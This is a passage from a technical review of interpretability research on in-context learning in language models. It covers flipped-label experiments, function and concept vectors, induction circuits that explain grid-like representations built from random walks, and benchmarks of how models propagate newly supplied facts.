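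More recent small models also have trouble with flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified reviews with 92.5 percent accuracy after eight correct examples and 47.4 percent after eight flipped ones. A score near 50 percent on a two-way choice means the model followed neither rule consistently. (The paper's main statistic, an "override rate" of zero, is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.) Size isn't the only factor, though. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned consistently flipped labels on some tasks.

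Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that when all eight examples had the label "cat", six small models preferred "dog" for descriptions of dogs at most 12 percent of the time. That could be a sensible reading of the examples, since always answering "cat" fits them perfectly. In a more informative second test, the labels were drawn from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". The labels seem to define the set of permitted answers, which may be part of why randomly reassigning the usual labels does so little harm.

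Liu also applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In the middle layers, "dog" ranked above "cat" nearly 100 percent of the time, whether the labels were balanced or all "cat". With the all-"cat" labels, this fell to zero by layer 14. Liu takes this to mean that the model encodes the right answer and later layers override it. But the score covers only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that favored "dog" for any input would produce the same score. The patching results are firmer evidence. In Pythia-1B, copying attention activations at three layers from a run with correct labels raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the correctly labeled run.

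A network can learn either way of using examples, depending on its training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. When the set was small, the networks learned to identify which process had produced a sequence and to retrieve its stored probabilities. When the set was large, they estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. The networks trained on a small set built a vector that represented the process and used it to adjust later layers. Researchers had already found similar vectors in large language models.

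### One vector for a task

If examples select a task, the model has to carry that selection to the last position in the prompt, where it produces the answer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector could carry it. They gave a model examples such as "apple → red, lime → green", followed by a dummy query, "plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer as a "task vector". They then ran the model on the real query, "corn →", without examples and replaced the activation at the arrow with the task vector. The vector came from the dummy query, so it contained nothing about corn. Across 18 simple tasks, this preserved about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 percent.

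The researchers also inserted a vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. Those examples changed verbs from present to past tense, while the vector came from examples that changed verbs to the "-ing" form. With the vector inserted, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues traced this kind of signal to individual attention heads. For antonyms, their method works as follows.

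1. They write many clean prompts, each with ten correct pairs and a new query such as "clean". For every head *j*, they record its output at the last token and average it over the clean prompts for task *t*. Averaging over different queries leaves mostly what the prompts have in common:

   **ā**(*j*, *t*) = mean output of head *j* over clean prompts for task *t*

2. They write corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" may be paired with "small". The pairs no longer show a rule.

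3. They run the model on a corrupted prompt *p*, replace the output of one head with its clean average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE:

   CIE(*j*, *p*) = P(right answer on *p*, with head *j* set to **ā**(*j*, *t*)) − P(right answer on *p*)

   If "dirty" has a probability of 0.05 on the corrupted prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head's CIE is 0.20.

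4. They average each head's CIE over corrupted prompts and over tasks, which gives its average indirect effect, and keep the highest-ranking heads. For GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.

5. They add up the clean averages of the selected heads. The sum is the function vector for the task:

   **v**(*t*) = sum of **ā**(*j*, *t*) over the selected heads

6. They add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network:

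   new **h** = **h** + **v**(*t*)

Todd and colleagues tested the function vectors on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten good examples. With no examples, GPT-J answered 5.5 percent of these queries correctly, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 percent. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. Adding an average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5 percent, so selecting particular attention heads helped. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text of the form "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the antonym 1.5 percent of the time without the vector and 55.2 percent of the time with it.

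The shuffled prompts show another limit of the 2022 finding about random labels. Given these prompts, GPT-J correctly answered only 39.1 percent of the questions it had answered correctly with good examples. Min and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed choice of answers, where the inputs and the list of labels may be enough to suggest the task. Shuffled pairs such as "hot" and "small" make it much less clear what the model should do with "clean".

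The same function vector works for every query, so it does not contain the answer. It had much less effect in late layers, which suggests later computation has to carry out the task. Its content is also hard to interpret. Under the logit lens, the antonym vector favored words such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", but a vector built to match its top 100 words scored 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the original.

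Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six models on 12 tasks, using vectors computed as the difference between average activations with and without examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, the vector steered the model to the right answer even though the logit lens could not find that answer at any layer of an unsteered run. A more flexible probe found it in five of those ten. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors mostly come from the colon just before an answer, so someone who reads activations elsewhere in the prompt may miss the task.

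A head's causal indirect effect shows that its output can help restore a task, but not that the model needs the head. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models need such heads by ablating them in 12 models. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks defined by examples far more than removing induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

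Other sets of heads may work too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects the heads whose output on a task differs most from their usual average, without a causal search. For one task, this method and the causal search had only two of ten heads in common, but the best vector from each set scored 0.40.

### How much each example contributes

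Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides the role of any single pair. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a separate function vector for each prompt and asked how its examples combine. To isolate one example, they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query. The function-vector heads then produced a smaller "sub-vector" for the example. They fitted the full vector as a weighted sum of these:

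**v**(prompt) ≈ *w*₁**v**₁ + *w*₂**v**₂ + … + *wₙ***v***ₙ*

In Google's Gemma-2-2b, the fitted vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). They explained at least 87.5 percent of the variance. Adding them to prompts without examples reproduced most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had similarly proposed that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples and acts like a single representative one.

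Wang and colleagues fitted the weights over a batch of prompts, so *w*₃ measures what the third position typically contributes, whichever pair is there. It doesn't measure how much "big → small" contributed to one particular answer.

Wang and colleagues measured attention in prompts where some examples fit more than one task. In a past-tense task, "put → put" would be ambiguous because it also fits plain copying, but "go → went" would not. One experiment used ten examples, three of them unambiguous. When the examples could not attend to one another, these three received 32 percent of the attention that the function-vector heads gave to examples, about the share they would get if all ten were treated equally. In the intact model they received 61 percent. Earlier examples evidently help the model identify which of the others are informative.

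Attention alone doesn't show that this improves the result, because what a head reads matters as well as how much. Wang and colleagues therefore separated routing, meaning which examples the heads attend to, from content, meaning what the heads take from them. They took each from either the intact run (1) or the run in which the examples were isolated (0). With *F*(routing, content) as the accuracy that the resulting function vector produces, they credited routing with its average benefit:

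routing's share = ½[*F*(1, 0) − *F*(0, 0)] + ½[*F*(1, 1) − *F*(0, 1)]

A similar formula gives content's share. Routing usually had the larger and more consistently positive share, while changes to content helped in some cases and hurt in others. The calculation divides credit between these two mechanisms and doesn't show how much each example contributed.

Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the same process may explain why models tolerate random labels. The model might give less weight to uninformative examples, and adding up the rest might average out the remaining noise.

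### The same concept in three formats

A function vector that represents the concept of an antonym should be much the same however the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. They presented each one in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations and ran them on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

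They ranked heads by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged over all three formats. The resulting function vectors grouped mainly by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts had a similarity close to zero. This was still the case when they used only the three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts that asked for the chosen word instead of its letter also formed their own group, so letter answers alone don't explain the separation.

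Orthogonal vectors can still have similar effects, so this geometry does not show that a function vector fails in a new format. Nadaf found that, for the tasks that worked best, vectors transferred with little loss between different wordings of a task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Once the task was accounted for, the similarity between two vectors predicted almost nothing about transfer. But the model produces the answer directly in all of those wordings. Multiple choice is a larger change because the model must also compare options.

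Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads that represent a concept in the same way across formats. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience:

1. For one head, they record its output on every prompt and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs.
2. They make a second table with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair.
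3. They compute the rank correlation between the two tables. A high score means that the head's outputs are more alike when the concept is the same.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the top-scoring heads. These heads lay at similar depths to the function-vector heads but were mostly different ones. The top 20 heads of each kind had one in common in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Qwen 2.5 72B. The separation was less complete among the top 100 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, where the two lists shared 28. Two random sets of 100 from that model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

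Opiełka and colleagues tested what each vector does using prompts that mixed two tasks. Each prompt gave three antonym pairs, then two English words with their French translations, then a query such as "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49 percent probability to "sa", which begins the French word *salé*, and 2 percent to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors extracted from other prompts. The table lists the pieces of text whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points.

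| Format of the prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model toward *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it toward an opening bracket, as if to begin an answer like (a) or (b). The concept vector pushed it toward "sweet" in all three cases. In another test, where the prompt contained Spanish antonyms, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model toward the Spanish antonym. The concept vector apparently strengthened the task without changing the language set by the prompt.

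### Whether concept heads drive the answer

These results suggest that the heads that best encode a concept are not the ones that most drive the answer. The heads that represent "antonym" most clearly do little to produce antonyms on the patching test. Patching across formats gave the same result. When Opiełka and colleagues copied activations from one format into corrupted prompts in another, none of the five most effective heads was a top-five concept head in any of the six directions, while between one and four were function-vector heads. Their effects were sometimes tiny, however. The largest was 0.02 from open-ended English to multiple choice, compared with 0.23 in the opposite direction.

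Yet concept vectors do steer the model, and in the "salty" example they raised "sweet" from 2 percent to about 50 percent. Concept heads must therefore affect some of what follows them. But in this model, Opiełka and colleagues added ten times the summed output of five heads, a strength they had chosen using antonym prompts. The result does not show that later layers respond to the direction at its natural size, and the same limitation applies to the arbitration vector of Farahani and colleagues.

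Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt has already introduced.

If that is right, the patching test could not have detected the concept heads. Its corrupted prompts contain pairs such as "house → cold", with no consistent relation to strengthen, so a head that only amplifies a task would score zero even if it mattered in ordinary prompts. The test also changes only one head at a time, and several concept heads might have to act together to have an effect. A low score therefore does not show that the concept heads' representation has no effect.

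Opiełka and colleagues leave two explanations open. Concept heads may detect the task and pass it to function-vector heads, which carry it out, or they may form a separate backup. To help decide whether the model uses concept heads at all, one could take the mixed prompt about "salty" and replace the outputs of many concept heads at once with their unamplified outputs from an otherwise similar prompt that begins with synonyms. If "sweet" became less likely and a synonym more likely, that would suggest the model can use the concept representation in that prompt. Recording the function-vector heads during the same swap would show whether the change reached the answer through them.

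## A map the model must infer from a list of words

A prompt can contain information that none of its sentences states. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple," "bird" and "sand," at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk over the grid, moving one word up, down, left or right at each step, and listed each word they reached. The model received only this list, which might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera."

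The prompt never mentions a grid, but consecutive words in the list are always neighbors on the grid, so a reader could reconstruct it from a long enough list. The arrangement was random, so the model can't have learned it in training. Any trace of the grid in the model's activations must therefore come from the list.

### Finding the grid in the activations

The model must continue the walk with a valid step. Park and colleagues scored the model by adding up the probabilities it gave to the current word's neighbors. If the neighbors of "apple" are "bird" and "house," and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it scores 0.8. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.19, because a word has three neighbors on average.

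To look for the grid inside Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers recorded the residual stream at one layer and averaged it over each word's occurrences in the last 50 positions, giving one vector for each of the 16 words. They then plotted these vectors along their first two principal components, the directions along which they vary most. As the walk grew longer, the points came to form a recognizable but slightly distorted grid. Words on a ring or a honeycomb gave similar results.

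Days of the week were a harder case because the model had already learned their order in training. When Park and colleagues scrambled the days around a ring, the first two components of the activations still showed the calendar order, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order anyway, so its behavior matched the less visible of the two structures.

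Two measures make it possible to judge such plots without relying on the eye. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the averages **h** of neighboring words:

energy = sum of ‖**h***ᵢ* − **h***ⱼ*‖² over all pairs of neighbors *i* and *j*

A lower energy means that neighbors on the grid are closer together in the activations. The energy would also be zero if all the averages were identical, so Lepori and colleagues divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words, not just neighbors. They also compute the distance correlation, across all pairs of words, between how far apart the two averages are and how many grid steps separate the words. A higher correlation means that the activations match the grid better.

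Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's score began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first reorganizes its representations to match the grid, which lets it predict valid steps. The timing fits this explanation but does not show that the predictions depend on the grid.

### How an induction circuit does the task

A model can do this task without a map. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Arditi proposes that the model uses induction, the same two-head copying as in Li and colleagues' toy transformer. Suppose "apple bird" appears early in the list and "apple" appears again later. A previous-token head has marked the early "bird" as following "apple," so an induction head can find it and raise the probability that "bird" comes next.

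Every word recalled this way is a valid step, because the walk only moves between neighbors. If "bird" sometimes followed "apple" and "house" sometimes did, the model can split its probability between them.

Park and colleagues had considered copying and argued against it. They supposed that a copying model would answer correctly whenever the walk had already visited the current word. For *n* words and a list of length *l*, they estimated the chance of this as

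1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)*ˡ*

On a grid of 25 words, a model that copies perfectly after seeing a word once reaches a score of 0.98 after 100 steps. Llama's score instead rose slowly at first and then faster, which rules out both this model and one that needs to see a word twice. Llama could still be copying in a way that becomes more reliable as the same pairs recur.

Arditi tested the proposal by ablation. He identified the heads using a method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). He showed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated once, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the previous token or to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. He then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and measured the model's score on the grid task.

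| Heads removed | Approximate score after a long walk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | just under 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

These heads clearly matter, but even without the top 32 induction heads, the model scored about twice chance, and its score kept improving as the list grew. Other heads may also do some copying, or the model may have another way to use the list. Without the top previous-token heads, however, its score stopped improving with more context.

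### Neighbor mixing as the source of the grid

According to Arditi, a model that only copies can still have activations that look like a map, because its previous-token heads produce the map as a side effect. These heads add information about the previous word to the current position, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbor of the current one. Over many occurrences, the average activation for "apple" therefore includes information about its neighbors "bird" and "house."

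Arditi modeled this with one step of mixing, in which each word's vector **e** gains the average of its neighbors' vectors:

new **e***ᵢ* = **e***ᵢ* + average of **e***ⱼ* over the neighbors *j* of *i*

A line of three words shows why this produces a map. Suppose the order is apple, bird, milk, and their vectors **a**, **b** and **m** have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The squared distance between any two of them is 1 + 1 = 2, so the vectors contain no trace of the order. After mixing, they become:

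- apple: **a** + **b**
- bird: **b** + ½**a** + ½**m**
- milk: **m** + **b**

Subtracting bird's vector from apple's leaves ½**a** − ½**m**, whose squared length is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. The squared distance between bird and milk is also 0.5. Subtracting milk's vector from apple's leaves **a** − **m**, so the squared distance between them is still 2. Mixing has moved neighbors closer together without moving the ends. Bird is now halfway between apple and milk, so the three points lie on a straight line in the right order.

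By both measures, the result is a map. The normalized energy falls from 4/6 to 1/3, and the distances between the mixed vectors are exactly proportional to the number of steps between the words, so the distance correlation is 1. Yet the calculation only added the vectors of each word's neighbors to its own, without determining the order of the words. Arditi applied the same calculation to 16 random vectors with 4,096 numbers each, and the first two principal components showed a clear four-by-four grid.

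In the model, each occurrence of a word mixes only with the neighbor just before it. The researcher then blends all the neighbors together by averaging across occurrences. When Arditi plotted individual positions, those where "math" followed "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math," as this account predicts.

The ablations also show that a visible grid is not enough for good predictions. Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid in the plot recognizable, but the model's score fell to 0.40. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid.

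Arditi acknowledges two gaps. A real attention head transforms what it copies rather than adding the previous word's whole vector. Previous-token heads are also active from the start of the list, but the grid becomes clear only late. Averaging over more occurrences can't easily explain the delay, since the researchers average over a window of fixed length.

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a mathematical account that may fill the second gap. They assume that attention at each position depends on the current word and is divided among the words it reads roughly in proportion to how often each has appeared. Under these assumptions, they prove that a word's activations approach a fixed vector as the list grows, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the position. The fixed vectors for neighboring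 words become more alike with each layer. On this account, the grid needs both a long list and many layers. The proof takes the attention patterns as given, though they report that their assumptions cover more than 70 percent of the attention connections in real models.

### Whether the predictions depend on the map

A map that arises as a side effect could still be useful to later layers. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the activation's first two principal components at the last word of the list to match the average for a different word. The model's top prediction was then a grid neighbor of that other word in 57 percent of cases, or 68 percent when they changed three components, compared with 17 percent when they changed nothing. They called this a partial causal effect.

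*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) used ten walks over one fixed arrangement of words to find three directions that contained most of the map, then deleted them from the model's activations. The score fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Deleting both the map and the top two previous-token heads lowered the score more than deleting either alone. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered the score to 28 percent, and deleting the map as well lowered it to 20 percent, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads help with the task.

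These results suggest that the directions aren't just a byproduct, but they don't show that the model uses the layout of the grid, because the same directions also distinguish one word from another. Changing an activation for "apple" to resemble the average for "rock" could make an induction head retrieve the words that followed "rock." Deleting the directions could erase some of the information about which word came before. Either change could therefore affect the predictions even if the model only copied pairs of words.

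### Two maps in one list

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from inference by mixing walks over two maps, a four-by-four grid and a ring of 16 words. They conclude that Llama-3.1-8B both copies pairs and infers the structure of the map, but each part of their evidence has a simpler explanation.

In one experiment, the grid and the ring used the same words, and half of the list's segments came from each. Plots of the averaged activations showed both maps, in separate pairs of principal components. The paper argues that copying would have produced a single blend, not two maps in orthogonal subspaces. But principal components are always orthogonal. Neighbor mixing would also add both sets of neighbors to the averages, and the paper did not test whether these would separate the same way. As a next step, it proposes measuring how well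 the components match each map.

The model also needed more evidence to adopt the grid than the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues attribute this to a bias against complex structures, as the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16. But a model that copies might also need less evidence for the ring, because each of the ring's connections recurs more often in a list of a given length.

Their main causal test used activation patching. They made 200 pairs of 1,400-word lists, one from the grid and one from the ring, both ending on the same word. They ran the model on the ring list and replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from the grid list. They measured how far the model's preference moved from the word's ring neighbors toward its grid neighbors, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the full difference between the two runs. The shift was 0.598 at layer 16,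 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

The result at layer 30 is close to guaranteed, because the model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last position and only one layer remains. Patching there largely transfers a finished answer. The effect at layer 16 is more informative, because it shows that much of the relevant information is already at the last position halfway through the network. But the model could have put it there during the grid run by copying pairs, using a map, or both.

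Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by looking separately at grid neighbors that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring list. Patching at layers 26 and 30 favored these neighbors too. They take this to mean that the effect is more than a replay of pairs the model has seen.

However, these pairs were missing only from the ring list. The patched activation came from the grid list, where a 1,400-word walk crosses each of the 24 connections about 58 times on average. An induction circuit could easily have copied these neighbors during the grid run, and patching would have carried the result over. Copying could be ruled out only if the pairs were missing from both lists.

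They also steered the model by adding the average difference between its activations on grid lists and on ring lists. Adding this difference at its natural size moved the preference 0.087 of the way from ring to grid, and adding five times as much moved it 0.449 of the way. Random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So the activations contain a direction related to the kind of map. But the score is the model's preference for grid neighbors minus its preference for ring neighbors, so it would also rise if the vector only weakened the recall of ring neighbors.

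Lower normalized energy should mean a closer match to the map, but in the paper's measurements it rose from 0.785 after a short list to 0.828 after a long one. The paper presents this as the geometry and the behavior changing together and doesn't explain why the energy rose. The rise may be noise, since it is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076. Sixteen unrelated vectors of equal length would score about 1.07 on this formula, so both values suggest some structure, but they give no evidence that it grew with context. The plots can still look more like a ring because they show only two directions, while the energy includes all 4,096.

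### Pairs the model never saw

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, ran the control that the two-graph study lacks. They used a hidden four-by-four grid in which each location had four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At each step of the walk, they wrote down one of the four at random. They kept certain pairs of words from neighboring locations out of the list, then tested those pairs at the end of a list of about 2,000 tokens.

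Google's Gemma-2-27B still favored words from neighboring locations over other words, even when those pairs had never occurred in the prompt, so recalling exact pairs can't explain the effect. The effect was smaller than for pairs the model had seen, but much larger than after a short list.

The model could still have used a looser kind of copying. Other words from the same two locations did occur together, and the words at each location were related in meaning. If several animals had been followed by foods, the model might predict a food after a new animal without representing where either group lies on the grid. Using unrelated words at each location would help test this. Hosseini and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, so their experiment does not show which representation produced the predictions.

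### Using the map for another purpose

In the experiments so far, the model has to continue the walk, which it can do well by copying. Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the map for anything else. They used OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words.

Their first experiment changed only where the list appeared. In the "prefilled" version, the list was the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the "instruction" version, the list was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models usually chose a valid word in the prefilled version but struggled in the instruction version, even with lists of 1,500 words. The models' activations matched the map about equally well in both versions, and slightly better in the instruction version where they differed.

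An induction circuit would explain the difference. In the prefilled version, the last token is a word from the walk, so an induction head can immediately look for its earlier occurrences. In the instruction version, several formatting tokens come between the walk and the reply, so the model must first retrieve the last word of the walk and then find what followed it earlier.

Their second experiment, adaptive world modeling, requires the map more directly. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and the model must apply the rule to a new word. The pairs in a two-step rule never appear side by side in the walk, so the model can't answer by recalling a single transition. The prompt uses examples because the list alone doesn't determine which direction is "down."

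The open models did poorly on most versions. Their best results were about 40 percent, on the 16-word grid with one-step and two-step rules, where guessing from a narrowed set of words would be right a third of the time. For the one-step rule, a model could pick any word that had appeared next to the query word. For the two-step rule, the grid has only eight possible pairs, which share no words. Six of them are in the examples, so excluding the query word leaves three words to guess from.

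The models might have failed this task because they did not understand the rule. To check, Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 percent on the 16-word grid. So the main difficulty was obtaining the map from the walk or using it. The words' activations also matched the map less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk.

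Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning that they play no causal role in these answers. They did not intervene on the representations, so their experiments support a narrower conclusion. The models may have used the representations too weakly or inaccurately to produce the right answer. Or the activations may never have contained a usable map. If neighbor mixing produced the geometry, the model may have encoded which words were neighbors but not which of them lay in the same direction, and a rule such as "two steps down" depends on direction.

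### Models that reason before they answer

Models that write a chain of thought could in principle work out the map in text. Lepori and colleagues gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro walks of 1,500 words or, for lines, 1,500 pairs of neighbors. Most of the models predicted the next word of a walk well, even when the walk was in a user's message. On the adaptive world modeling task, some did reasonably well on lines, but performance fell sharply on grids.

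The two Gemini models could learn the rule, since they answered almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. They could often say that a walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, but this was a lenient test because they did not have to place any word correctly. The models scored higher when they were told the size of the grid and that the examples mapped one position to another, but they still made mistakes.

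The effect of the chain of thought was mixed. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often hurt its performance on both tasks, but turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning often helped, sometimes by a lot. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may then have relied on its internal representations instead of on faulty written reasoning. They could not check this because they had no access to either model's activations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, so these scores may not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

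### Examples from other maps

More recent work on open models shows that a different prompt can make the map more useful. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) began the prompt with solved versions of the two-step problem. Each had its own walk, its own examples of the rule and a correct answer. The words were in different places every time, so the model could not copy the final answer from an earlier problem.

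Giving the models up to 32 solved problems improved accuracy for three sizes of Qwen3 on all five kinds of grid in the study. Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models also improved. Solved problems helped even when they came from grids of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar approach without success, but they used only three solved problems, all with the same arrangement of words.

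Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the final walk to predict which words were neighbors. The probes did equally well with and without solved problems in the prompt, and the normalized energy stayed about the same, so the improvement did not come from a better map. However, probes trained on prompts with solved problems did not work on prompts without them. The model apparently encoded the same neighbor relations along different directions in the two cases.

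They then tested whether the answer depended on the directions the probe had found. They deleted these directions from the activations at every occurrence of the words in the final walk, trained a new probe to find what remained, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they deleted random directions, changing the activations by the same amount. Deleting the probe's directions reduced the probability of the right answer more than deleting random ones, and this gap was larger when the prompt contained solved problems. So the solved problems made the answer depend more on a representation that was already present.

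Two other changes fit this result. In Qwen3-4B, the last position attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples of the rule. The words in those examples also matched the map more closely, a match that Lepori and colleagues had found lacking.

Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that this explains only part of the improvement, and that the solved problems may also teach models to eliminate words that the examples have already used. Their control accounts for the damage that deleting any directions would cause, but not for the damage from deleting other information the task requires. The probe identifies which words are neighbors, and a model could use that information without a map. To find the word two steps below "apple," it could recall that "bird" is a neighbor of "apple" and "milk" is a neighbor of "bird," and use the examples to choose among the words it reached. Deleting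 the neighbor relations would hurt this strategy as much as one based on a grid.

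## New facts that a multi-step answer depends on

Suppose a prompt states that Nintendo has moved its headquarters from Kyoto to Toronto. If a user asks which city the headquarters is in, the model can copy "Toronto" from the prompt. If the user asks which country it is in, copying won't work, because the word "Canada" is not in the prompt. The model has to combine the injected fact with parametric knowledge:

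1. Nintendo's headquarters is in Toronto (from the prompt).
2. Toronto is in Canada (from training).
3. So Nintendo's headquarters is in Canada.

Researchers call this knowledge propagation. Wrong answers can hint at what went wrong. A model that answers "Toronto" has repeated the fact without taking the second step, and one that answers "the United States" has probably used the new city but placed it in the wrong country. "Japan" is harder to interpret. The model may still place the headquarters in Kyoto, or it may have gone straight from "Nintendo" to "Japan" without identifying a city. In that case it could still answer "Toronto" when asked for the city.

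Even an answer of "Canada" isn't conclusive, because any mention of Toronto makes "Canada" more likely. A useful control would be a prompt saying that a Toronto newspaper reviewed Nintendo's latest console, since the answer should still be Japan. As in the refund test, the edit must also change the right answer. Moving the company to Osaka wouldn't do that, because Osaka is also in Japan.

### Testing models on facts they lack

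In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,500 questions, with 500 each on general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Each general-knowledge question chains together two to six facts, such as the city of a company's headquarters, from the public database Wikidata.

1. They break each question into the facts it requires, about four or five on average.
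2. They ask the model about each fact separately, ten times. The model counts as knowing the fact if the right answer is its most common response.
3. They ask the full question, once without help and once with the facts the model lacked.

The paper calls the supplied facts "conflicting knowledge", but a model can lack a fact without having learned anything that contradicts it. For the Wikidata facts, the instructions were to make an educated guess and always name something, so a wrong answer may have been only a guess.

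Feng and colleagues supplied the facts in four ways: appending them to the question, appending them and letting the model reason for longer, fine-tuning the model on them, and storing them in an external memory. The memory method, MeLLo, splits the question into smaller ones and looks up a fact for each. A response passed only if its answer was right and its written reasoning included every required fact, either explicitly or by implication. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed on the Wikidata questions.

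| Model | No facts | Appended | Appended, longer thinking | Fine-tuned | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | – | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 73.6 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (o4-mini for longer thinking) | 22.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 | – | – |

Appending the facts helped the Qwen3 and GPT models greatly but barely helped Llama. It also made little difference in programming, where GPT-4.1-mini's score rose only from 35.9 to 36.8 percent. Fine-tuning on the facts alone had almost no effect. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports better results from training on questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step.

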